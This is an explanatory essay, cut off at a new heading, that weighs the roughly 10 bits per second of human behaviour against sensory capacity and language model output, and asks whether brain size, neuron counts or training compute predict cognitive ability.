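The 1 bit is the entropy of English, the average number of bits each new character gives a reader who has seen the text so far. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. But English is so regular that readers can often guess what comes next. After "the next let", almost all of them will guess "t". In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter, and from the number of guesses they needed he estimated that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Those values would give the typist between 6 and 13 bits per second. Typists rely on the same regularity, and they slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

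Perhaps the typist's brain is faster than the fingers. To test this, Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. Tommy Cherry's 2023 record took 12.78 seconds, and he spent about 5.5 of them looking at the cube. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements (the preprint misprints the exponent as 16), or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one of them takes 65 bits:

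65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds = 11.8 bits per second

Expert Rubik's Cube solvers tend to spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it. Zheng and Meister argue that if slow fingers were what limited their speed, turning should take much longer than looking.

The cuber also has to memorise the arrangement, which may be what takes the time. Memory contests suggest that having to remember something for longer doesn't slow people down much. In one event, competitors study a shuffled deck of 52 cards and begin to recall its order five minutes after first seeing it. The 2018 record holder studied the deck for 12.74 seconds. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the record holder took in 17.7 bits per second, more than the cuber. Neither contest measures perception without any memory, and Zheng and Meister doubt that anyone could measure it.

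A brain implant that bypasses the muscles would be a more direct test. Zheng and Meister predict that even Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, will get no more than about 10 bits per second out of a person, a rate a telephone can already carry. The implants they cite are too slow to test that prediction. A 2021 implant decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and a 2023 implant decoded intended speech at 62 words per minute, or about 5 bits per second.

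The figure for the senses comes from the cones, the eye's cells for daylight vision. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, so it has about 100 distinguishable levels, and it can change about 20 times per second. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives about 270 bits per second (20 × log₂ 100²). The six million cones of one eye could together transmit 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second, roughly 10⁸ times the typist's rate. This ratio is the unexplained number in the interview's title.

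The ratio compares the cones' maximum capacity with people's measured output. Cones would reach 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second only if the light on each one varied strongly, rapidly and independently of the light on its neighbours, but in an ordinary scene neighbouring cones receive similar light. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 10⁸ bits per second (a million fibres × 50 spikes per second × 2 bits per spike), so the retina compresses the signal at least tenfold. The gap is still enormous, but its size depends on where one measures the input.

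### A range of 5 to 50 bits per second

Zheng and Meister collected rates for twelve activities, which the table lists from slowest to fastest.

| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in five minutes |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 | reaction time rises with the number of lamps |
| Playing Tetris | about 7 | where and how to place each piece |
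| Typing English | 10 | 1 bit per character |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 | 1 bit per key press |
| Moving an arm between targets | 10–12 | speed and accuracy in laboratory tasks |
| Blindfolded speedcubing | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
| Listening to English | about 13 | 160 words per minute, 1 bit per character |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 7 to 9 letters per glance of 200 to 250 milliseconds |
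| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 | typically two objects, out of 1,000 possible, in half a second |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 | information density × speed of speech |

The figure of "about 10" bits per second summarises a tenfold range. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the range as five to 20 bits per second, which leaves out the last three rows of the table. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, written for the implant maker Paradromics, gives the limit as less than 50 bits per second, which fits the table better.

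The estimates differ partly because they were calculated differently. Listening and speaking involve the same signal, yet the estimate is 13 bits per second for listening and 39 for speaking. Zheng and Meister point out that the speaking figure, from a study of 17 languages, still includes much of the redundancy of speech, so the true rate is lower. The same correction can't lower the figure for reading, which already assumes one bit per character. Ordinary readers take in English about three to four times as fast as an expert types it, so 10 bits per second isn't an upper limit.

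Some of the entries are also very rough. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister allow up to 36 placements per piece and three or four pieces per second, which gives 16 to 21 bits per second rather than the 7 they list. Still, other researchers get results of the same order of magnitude. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for people pointing with a mouse.

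A fourfold error hardly matters to Zheng and Meister, who want to explain a 10⁸-fold difference, but it matters much more when comparing a person with a language model, because their information rates are much closer.

### Does unconscious movement count?

The twelve activities don't include standing or walking. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including these would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said, although he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". In 2025 he and a colleague, Pruszynski, published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second".

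Meister responds to such objections in Neith's article for Caltech's magazine, *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. He says unconscious processing could be faster in principle, but he knows of no case in which it has provably helped someone learn or respond faster than expected.

There is little direct evidence either way. Zheng and Meister analysed published data on tethered fruit flies that tried to turn with a rotating scene, and found an information rate of 0.62 bits per second. A single neuron in a fly's visual system transmits roughly 100 times as much information per second about such a scene. This suggests that automatic control of movement can be slow too, but the data cover only one dimension of flight.

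An upright body, like a pencil on its tip, falls unless something keeps correcting it, and the corrections require information about which way it is falling. The Data Rate Theorem gives the lowest information rate that can stabilise such a system. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) derives a related limit that also applies to systems that are stable without correction.

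In a crude model, a standing person is a weight on a rigid rod, one metre above the ankles. By the theorem, controlling forward and backward sway then requires at least 4.5 bits per second, and controlling sideways sway requires the same again. Stiff ankles and two feet on the ground would lower the requirement. Even so, just staying upright might take about as many bits per second as typing. The theorem gives only a minimum, so we can't use it to determine whether the true rate is "vastly higher".

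The dispute is partly about what to count. Zheng and Meister point out that someone who records movements in microns will distinguish more of them, and therefore count more bits, than someone who records them in centimetres. Suppose an observer measures the angles of 20 of a person's joints ten times per second. Sorting each angle into one of 16 positions gives up to 800 bits per second, and sorting it into one of 1,024 gives up to 2,000 for the same movements.

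Zheng and Meister get around this by giving the person a task. For a typist, striking a different key is a different action, but holding a key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 isn't. Their formula for the information rate is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions over one second, which measures how uncertain an observer is about what the person will do. C is the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the context, which counts as noise. If a typist copies perfectly, anyone who has the manuscript can predict every keystroke, so H(A|C) is zero and all of H(A) is signal.

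Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, therefore interprets the 10 bits per second as the rate at which people make high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube decides a few times per second which face to turn. Positioning the fingers, steadying the grip and correcting by touch take a lot of precise control, but add nothing to the total because they carry out a choice that Zheng and Meister have already counted. Jiang leaves open whether the brain forms plans faster than behaviour reveals.

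On this interpretation, Sauerbrei can be right about the nervous system while Zheng and Meister are right about deliberate choices. This qualification is easily lost. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) states that the figure applies to all human behaviours, and cites Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's reply only as an example of how the claim upsets people.

### A language model at 400 bits per second

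Suppose a language model writes 100 tokens per second for one user. At four characters per token and one bit per character, it produces 400 bits of information per second. That is 40 times the typist's rate and about ten times the rate of speech.

The comparison is fair if the model is copying text, as the typist is. A model that copies a manuscript without mistakes transmits 400 bits per second, much faster than any person can. But people rarely use language models to copy text, and the comparison is not fair when the model has to compose something.

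One of the problems is that gibberish can have a high information rate. Random letters carry 4.7 bits each, so a typist who copied them at just three keystrokes per second would transmit 14 bits per second, more than with ordinary prose. A language model that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) would put out 17 bits per token, or 1,700 bits per second at 100 tokens per second. Although the output would be gibberish in both cases, the formula would give the full 1,700 if the model's task were to copy a list of random tokens, and zero if it were making them up, because all the bits would then be noise.

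The opposite problem arises with a model that always picks the most likely token. Such a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, apart from the effects of small numerical differences between runs. Suppose the prompt is 50 characters of English, or about 50 bits, and the model takes five seconds to write a reply of 500 tokens. The reply contains 2,000 bits by the typist's arithmetic. But there can't be more different replies than there are different prompts, so the reply carries at most 50 bits, or 10 bits per second, for someone who has a copy of the model. If that person has also seen the prompt, they could have generated the reply themselves, so it carries no information for them, even if it makes an excellent argument.

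Most services pick tokens with some randomness, which makes replies harder to predict. The randomness doesn't raise the limit, because the formula subtracts the added unpredictability as noise. A reply can't carry more information about the prompt than the prompt contains.

An argument is useful to readers who couldn't have worked it out for themselves. Shannon's measure doesn't capture this, because in his theory the receiver already knows everything that follows from what they know. For the same reason, a mathematical proof adds no bits to its axioms. A reader who doesn't have the model may also learn facts it picked up in training, so the reply does carry information for that reader. How much depends on what the reader already knows, and the model's speed doesn't determine it.

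A similar problem arises when the formula is applied to human writers. If ten novelists each write a story about a lighthouse, an observer who knows only the task can't predict what any of them will write. Taken literally, the formula counts everything they invent as noise. It suits tasks with a correct response, such as copying, memorising or reacting to a lamp. Zheng and Meister say that their examples all have some criterion for a correct solution.

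Conveying more bits does not necessarily mean thinking better. A chess beginner who picks moves at random, for example, conveys at least as many bits per move as a grandmaster. Frederick Eberhardt, a Caltech philosopher whom Neith interviewed, is puzzled that AI systems handle far more than 10 bits per second yet, in his view, produce only "a glimmer" of what human thought can do. This is puzzling only if more bits should mean better thought.

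Speed matters when a task is timed. When programs played StarCraft against people, the organisers had to limit the programs to a rate of actions that a person could sustain. But Zheng and Meister go further and predict that machines will excel at every human task "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". Their measurements don't support this prediction, because Zheng and Meister measured how fast people act and didn't test whether faster machines do better.

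### What a child sees and what a model reads

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, uses information rates to argue that a machine trained only on text can't learn what a child knows. In one version of his comparison, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and two million optic-nerve fibres have each delivered about one byte per second. That comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10¹³ bytes at four one-byte characters per token. By this count, the child has seen twice as much data as the model was trained on.

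The result depends on where we measure the child's input. If we use Zheng and Meister's capacity for the cones of one eye, the child has received about 190 times as much data as the model. If we use their figure of 10 bits per second, the child has received 5.8 × 10⁸ bits, or about 70 megabytes. At one bit per character, the model's training text holds 100,000 times as much as the child received. Zheng and Meister calculate that even a person who absorbed 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years would acquire less than four gigabytes.

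LeCun's conclusion about learning depends on the premise that a byte arriving through the optic nerve teaches a child at least about as much as a byte of text teaches a model. One objection is that vision is highly redundant, since what a child sees at one moment is mostly what the child saw a moment before. LeCun answers that learners need redundancy, because there is nothing to learn from data without regularities. This is a good answer to the objection, but it undermines the comparison, because a count of bytes doesn't measure how much a learner can get from them. A child could take in just as many bytes from random noise, which has no redundancy, or from a blank wall, which is almost entirely redundant, and learn little or nothing.

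Zheng and Meister think the eye's input teaches very little unless a person consciously takes it in. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. The kittens saw only edges within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning this completely would take only about two bits (log₂(180/40)). But those bits describe only one statistic of the scene, the orientation of its edges. Children also learn what objects look like, how they fall and which ones break, and the experiment doesn't measure how many bits that takes.

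Children who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason, so those abilities can't require 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerve. LeCun could reasonably reply that these children still learn what text leaves out by touching, hearing, moving around and trying things. To measure how much vision contributes, researchers would have to train similar models on different amounts of video and text and compare how much each additional byte improves their scores on the same tests.

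### Turning tokens into workers

People also convert the writing rate of AI systems into a number of workers. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. The simplest method is to divide the tokens per second that the hardware can produce by the tokens per second that one worker produces.

How many people one chip can match in writing output depends on the kind of work they do. One Rubin chip running Llama 3 70B for a single user can write at most about 137 tokens per second. The typist's 10 characters per second are 2.5 tokens, so the chip matches 55 typists. But few people type all day, and someone who finishes 1,000 words of a report in an eight-hour day averages 0.04 tokens per second. The chip matches about 3,200 such people over the same eight hours. Running it day and night would triple that number, and serving many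 users at once would raise it further.

This division assumes that each of the model's tokens advances the work as much as one of the person's. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer. If a model writes 50 tokens of reasoning for every token of the report, the number of report writers falls from 3,200 to about 62. The person also thought before writing, but nobody knows how many tokens that silent thinking is worth. If somebody has to check everything the model writes, the number of checkers may limit the output more than the number of chips.

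Counting finished jobs would give a sounder conversion. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours, and a model uses a million tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. At 137 tokens per second, each attempt takes about two hours, so a success takes about four hours on average. The chip then does the work of two people, provided that checking which attempts succeeded takes no time or effort. If the model never succeeds, the chip replaces nobody, however many tokens it writes. These numbers are invented, but a researcher could measure each of them for a real job.

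## Does more hardware go with more cognitive ability?

Researchers can't measure a brain's FLOP/s directly, so they compare brains by volume or number of neurons, which are both rough indicators of hardware capacity. If more hardware means more ability, species with more neurons should do better in behavioural tests, and so should people with larger brains. AI systems allow a better test because developers know and can choose how much compute they use to train a model.

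### Neurons in elephants and whales

An African elephant's brain weighs about 4.6 kilograms, three times as much as a human brain. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male, three times the usual human figure of 86 billion. The researchers broke the brain down into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that belonged to neurons and counted samples under a microscope. Elephants don't write or do algebra, so a large number of neurons isn't sufficient for human abilities.

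The elephant has 97.5 per cent of its neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement and contributes to some kinds of thought. Most cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and have only a handful of inputs each, so a neuron count is a poor guide to how many operations a brain performs. The elephant has 45 cerebellar neurons for each neuron in its cortex, while other mammals average about four. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect that the extra ones help to control the trunk or to process very low-pitched calls. The elephant's cortex has 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human average of 16.3 billion.

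They conclude that human abilities go with the number of neurons in the cortex, not in the whole brain. But the group had previously proposed that the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum was the best predictor, and the elephant far exceeds humans on that measure. Revising a hypothesis after a failed prediction is reasonable, but the elephant can't then count as an independent test of the revised version. Researchers had already tried brain mass, cortex mass and the amount of folding, and some other species exceeds humans on each of these. If they keep looking for a measure that puts humans first, they will eventually find one, whether or not it is related to ability.

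Whales could test the cortical hypothesis, but researchers disagree about how many neurons they have. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports that the long-finned pilot whale has twice as many neurons in its neocortex as a human. The neocortex makes up most of the cortex, so if the count is right, the hypothesis implies that pilot whales are cleverer than people. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), including Herculano-Houzel, argue that such figures are far too high. Earlier researchers had counted cells in sampled slices of minke whale cortex and estimated a total of 12.8 billion neurons. The 2025 team used the elephant method on half of one minke whale's brain, doubled the result and got 3.2 billion. Nobody has yet applied both methods to the same pilot whale to settle the matter.

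Body size complicates these comparisons. In 2023, Herculano-Houzel estimated neuron counts for dinosaurs from the shape of their skulls and argued that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared important cognitive features with monkeys and apes. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues reply in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) that neuron numbers rise with body mass in birds and mammals, so a very large animal could have many neurons without being unusually clever. They also cite studies of small-brained fish that share some cognitive abilities with primates and other large-brained animals.

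### Self-control in 36 species

In the best-known attempt to compare many species on the same tests, MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food out of an opaque tube through its open ends. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal gets used to finding food under container A, then watches the experimenter move the food to container B. It fails if it still searches under A. Brain volume predicted a species' success better than anything else the researchers examined, including social group size.

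Only seven of the 36 species were birds. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, therefore repeated the cylinder task with 25 birds from three species of the crow family. Ravens succeeded in every trial, as chimpanzees had, though their brains are about a twenty-sixth the size. Jackdaws succeeded in 97 per cent of trials and gorillas in 94 per cent, though a gorilla's brain is 94 times as large as a jackdaw's. A large brain therefore isn't necessary for this task. Ravens and chimpanzees may still differ in self-control, because perfect scores hide any differences above the level the task requires.

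Among the ten bird species tested in the two studies, those with larger brains did better. This correlation does not hold between birds and apes, perhaps because bird brains have more densely packed neurons.

Among mammals, the correlation may hold only for monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) reanalysed MacLean and colleagues' data and found that only this group did better than chance on the A-not-B task. MacLean and colleagues had found a significant link between brain size and score in monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not in other mammals (p = 0.71). The correlation also depends on the type of ability. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* describes tests of 203 songbirds and their relatives from 15 species. Those with larger brains were better at getting food out of awkward places, but not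 at self-control or at learning which cue led to a reward.

It is also doubtful whether the tasks measure self-control. In *The comparative science of "self-control"*, Beran objects that self-control involves choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later, while these tasks only require an animal to hold back a movement. A badly chosen task can also make a species look less able than it is. Asian elephants did poorly for their brain size on the A-not-B task, which requires an animal to watch a person's hands, but elephants rely more on smell, touch and hearing than on sight.

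In *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task*, Hope, Jacobson and colleagues (2026) gave 16 elephants a version of the cylinder task that suited them better. Each elephant learned to reach its trunk around an opaque box to an opening, then faced a transparent box with holes that let out the smell of the food. The elephants were about as fast with the transparent box as with the opaque one. They may have shown good self-control, or the food behind the clear panel may just not have tempted them. In a second test, Hope and colleagues turned the box so its opening faced a new direction. The elephants slowed down at first, which suggests they had a habit to overcome, but improved within a few trials.

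These results can't be combined directly with the elephant neuron count, which comes from an African elephant. African and Asian elephants differ in both brain size and brain proportions, according to *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* (Shah, Heise and colleagues, 2025).

### Brain size and test scores in people

Comparing people with each other avoids most of these problems, because they all have the same kind of brain and can take the same tests. Researchers measure people's brain volume in a scanner and calculate its correlation, r, with their scores on intelligence tests. An r of 0 means no linear relationship and an r of 1 means a perfect one. The square of r is the share of the variance in scores that one could predict from brain volume alone.

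The largest meta-analysis, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), pooled results from more than 26,000 people. It repeated the calculation under many reasonable choices about which studies to include and how to analyse them. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* studied a single British sample and combined four tests into one general score. The table shows how estimates of the correlation have changed.

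| Estimate | People | r | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study with brain scans | healthy men only | 0.51 | 26% |
| Meta-analysis of 2005 | 1,530 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Larger meta-analysis of 2015 | 6,778 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Reanalysis with healthy adults only | 1,758 | 0.31 | 10% |
| UK Biobank | 18,426 | 0.276 | 8% |
| Pietschnig and colleagues | over 26,000 | 0.24 (0.10 to 0.37) | 6% (1% to 14%) |

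The early estimates were probably too high, partly because researchers were more likely to publish strong results. But poor intelligence tests add noise, which weakens a correlation. The reanalysis of healthy adults found a correlation of 0.39, or 15 per cent of the variance, in studies that used better tests.

A correlation of 0.24 is real but of little use for judging an individual. Intelligence test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If all we know about someone is that their brain is one standard deviation larger than average, we should expect them to score 3.6 points above average (0.24 × 15). The error in that prediction has a standard deviation of 14.6 points, compared with 15 if we didn't know their brain size. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 58 per cent of the time, if brain size and test scores both follow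 a normal distribution.

The correlation doesn't carry over from individuals to groups either. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* points out that men and women differ substantially in average brain size but little or not at all in average intelligence. Other features of the brain's structure and connections probably make up for the difference in size. The correlation also doesn't show that volume itself helps, since good childhood nutrition, for instance, could increase both brain size and test scores.

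### Simulations as large as a brain

Another way to test whether hardware is enough is to build a brain-sized network and see what it does. Researchers at Fudan University tried this in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu and colleagues, 2024). Their largest simulation had 86 billion model neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. AI Impacts estimates that a real brain has about four to seven times as many synapses. The simulation ran on 14,012 GPUs. At 10¹³ FLOP/s each, a modest rate for such chips, they would supply 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than 100 times Carlsmith's best guess of what is enough to match a brain.

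The simulation reproduced activity patterns seen in scans of a resting person's brain and some of the brain's responses during a visual task. It couldn't talk, plan or take an intelligence test. The researchers based its wiring on brain scans, which show thick bundles of fibres but not single synapses, so the model lacked the particular connections a person acquires by learning.

In 2025 a team that included the Allen Institute in Seattle used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulated neurons were far more detailed than those in the Fudan simulation. But a cortex without the rest of the brain or a body can't look for food or run a maze. Such simulations are useful for studying how activity spreads through a brain. They also show that a computer can do enough arithmetic to simulate as many neurons as a brain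 has and still be unable to do what the brain does.

### What training compute predicts

AI developers have better evidence that hardware matters, because they can train the same kind of model at many sizes. They have found that a model's prediction error, or loss, falls predictably as compute rises, and they call these regularities scaling laws. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would always give p = 1 and have a loss of zero.

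Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models for a 2022 paper and fitted a formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never completely predictable. Other researchers have since disputed the exact constants, but not the equation's general form.

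Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. If both numbers rise tenfold, training takes 100 times as much compute and the loss falls to 1.81, which halves the avoidable part of the error from 0.25 to 0.12. This means the typical probability the model gives to the right token (the geometric mean, e^−L) rises from 14.4 to 16.3 per cent.

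You can't tell from the formula what a model with a loss of 1.81 can do that a model with a loss of 1.94 can't. A steady improvement in prediction can look like a sudden leap on a test. Suppose a task requires a 20-token answer, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts. With 90 per cent accuracy per token, it succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts, with 95 per cent accuracy in 36 per cent, and with 99 per cent accuracy in 82 per cent.

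Researchers disagree about how consistently test scores improve as the loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on this relationship in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Scores came close to a straight line in only 39 per cent of cases, even after mathematical transformations meant to straighten the curve. Some abilities appeared abruptly, and larger models did worse on some tasks. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup could also change the trend completely.

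*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It finds that a simple law fits well when benchmark accuracy is related directly to training FLOP, rather than through the loss. The two results are compatible if the law holds when developers keep their methods fixed but fails when the data, the tasks or the way of asking questions change. Comparisons between models from different companies usually involve such changes.

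Developers can also raise a model's scores after pre-training, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, solve problems and give answers that people prefer. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can shift scores substantially while pre-training compute stays the same. If developers post-train a model on tasks like those in the test, its scores may also fit a neat trend but be a poor guide to its other abilities.

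### The same score for less compute

The compute needed to train an AI system to a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that training an image classifier to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

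At the slow end of that interval, the compute required halves every 14 months, which is a 1.8-fold reduction per year and a 20-fold reduction over five years. At the fast end, it halves every 5 months, which is a 5.3-fold reduction per year and a 4,000-fold reduction over five years. These estimates describe prediction error, and the reduction for a particular skill may be larger or smaller.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is probably an example of better methods improving a model without more training compute. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the previous whole-numbered version. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier, but did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. The compute comparison is an estimate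 because OpenAI hasn't published either figure.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI put its effort into post-training. Since about September 2024, developers have known how to train models to reason at length before answering, which made extra post-training unusually productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new techniques could match the performance from spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on ordinary post-training. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving on pre-training a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

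A larger training run doesn't guarantee a better product, and GPT-4.5 was an earlier example. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute of the largest training runs was growing fivefold per year.

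### One model, two scores

Test conditions can change a score even when the model and its training stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent in one set of runs and 99.9 per cent in another.

The runs differed in the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses memory features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. ARC Prize tried six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

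| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

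The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is as clear within each row. Every run with the Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less than every run with the Standard harness. Cost is only a stand-in for FLOP, but the Provider Adapter also used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved. Astra scored lower and cost more to run when it couldn't keep its earlier reasoning. Even within the Standard harness, the highest-scoring run cost the least, probably because a model that misunderstands a game wastes many turns on it.

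The Standard harness is better for comparing models, while the Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with the tools its developer intended. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found when it corrected TNW's own coverage. Many reports had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

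### The case for compute

Compute still matters. GPT-5 mostly shows that OpenAI found a better place to use it. Epoch AI estimates that with the new techniques, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. It also expected the saving to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up much of the compute budget, and predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5.

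Discovering better methods also takes compute. The estimate for GPT-5 covers only the final training run, not the experiments that came before it. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users. A company with more chips can try more ideas, so some of the gains that seem to come from better methods may really come from more compute.

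The most direct evidence comes from models that share a method. In 2024 Meta released eight Llama 3 language models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They came out within eight months of one another, so they were probably trained with similar efficiency. tmychow's newsletter article *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a trend between their pre-training compute and their benchmark scores, then used it to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given ten times the pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. It could still disappoint OpenAI, because rivals had found cheaper ways to improve their models.

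Eight models are a small sample, and they aren't fully independent. Meta made the two smallest partly by cutting down a larger Llama model and training them on larger models' outputs, so their own training compute understates the compute needed to produce them. Still, a developer planning a model knows how much compute it will use long before anyone can test it. Data quality and the engineers' skill matter too, but they are much harder to measure. Training compute is a very good single measure for predicting which of two models from the same family will do better.

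### Necessary, sufficient or correlated?

In brains, more hardware correlates only weakly and unevenly with more cognitive ability. A large brain isn't necessary for the abilities that researchers have tested across species, since members of the crow family have them with small brains. A high total neuron count isn't sufficient for human abilities, since elephants have more neurons than humans do but lack those abilities. No experiment can show how many neurons language or mathematics requires, because humans are the only species that has both. The number of neurons in the cortex may predict cognitive ability better than brain size does, but this depends on which counts of whale cortical neurons are right.

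Compute isn't sufficient for cognitive ability in machines either, whether it is used to train a model, run it or simulate neurons. Some compute is necessary, but the amount depends on the method. With a fixed method and fixed data, a developer needs more compute to reach a lower loss, roughly as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts. A better method reduces the compute needed, so the amount used for today's best model isn't a minimum for the next one.

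Hardware correlates with cognitive ability much more strongly among machines than among people, at least within one family of models, partly because the hardware varies much more. The largest Llama 3 model has about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, while no healthy adult has a brain even three times as large as another's. Developers can also hold the method constant and change only the compute, so they know that compute itself causes much of the improvement. Neither advantage helps in comparing a brain with a chip, because they don't belong to the same family and nobody can hold the method constant between them.

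## Did forecasts based on brain comparisons come true?

If a computer as powerful as a brain can do what a brain does, a forecaster can predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating the brain's operations per second and extending the trend in computer speeds or prices until computers match it. Hans Moravec, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil published forecasts of this kind between 1978 and 2005, and most of the dates they gave for the hardware have now passed.

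Each forecast predicts when the hardware will arrive and what AI will be able to do at that point. The hardware could arrive on time even if computing power had nothing to do with ability, so only the prediction about ability tests the comparison with brains.

### Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil

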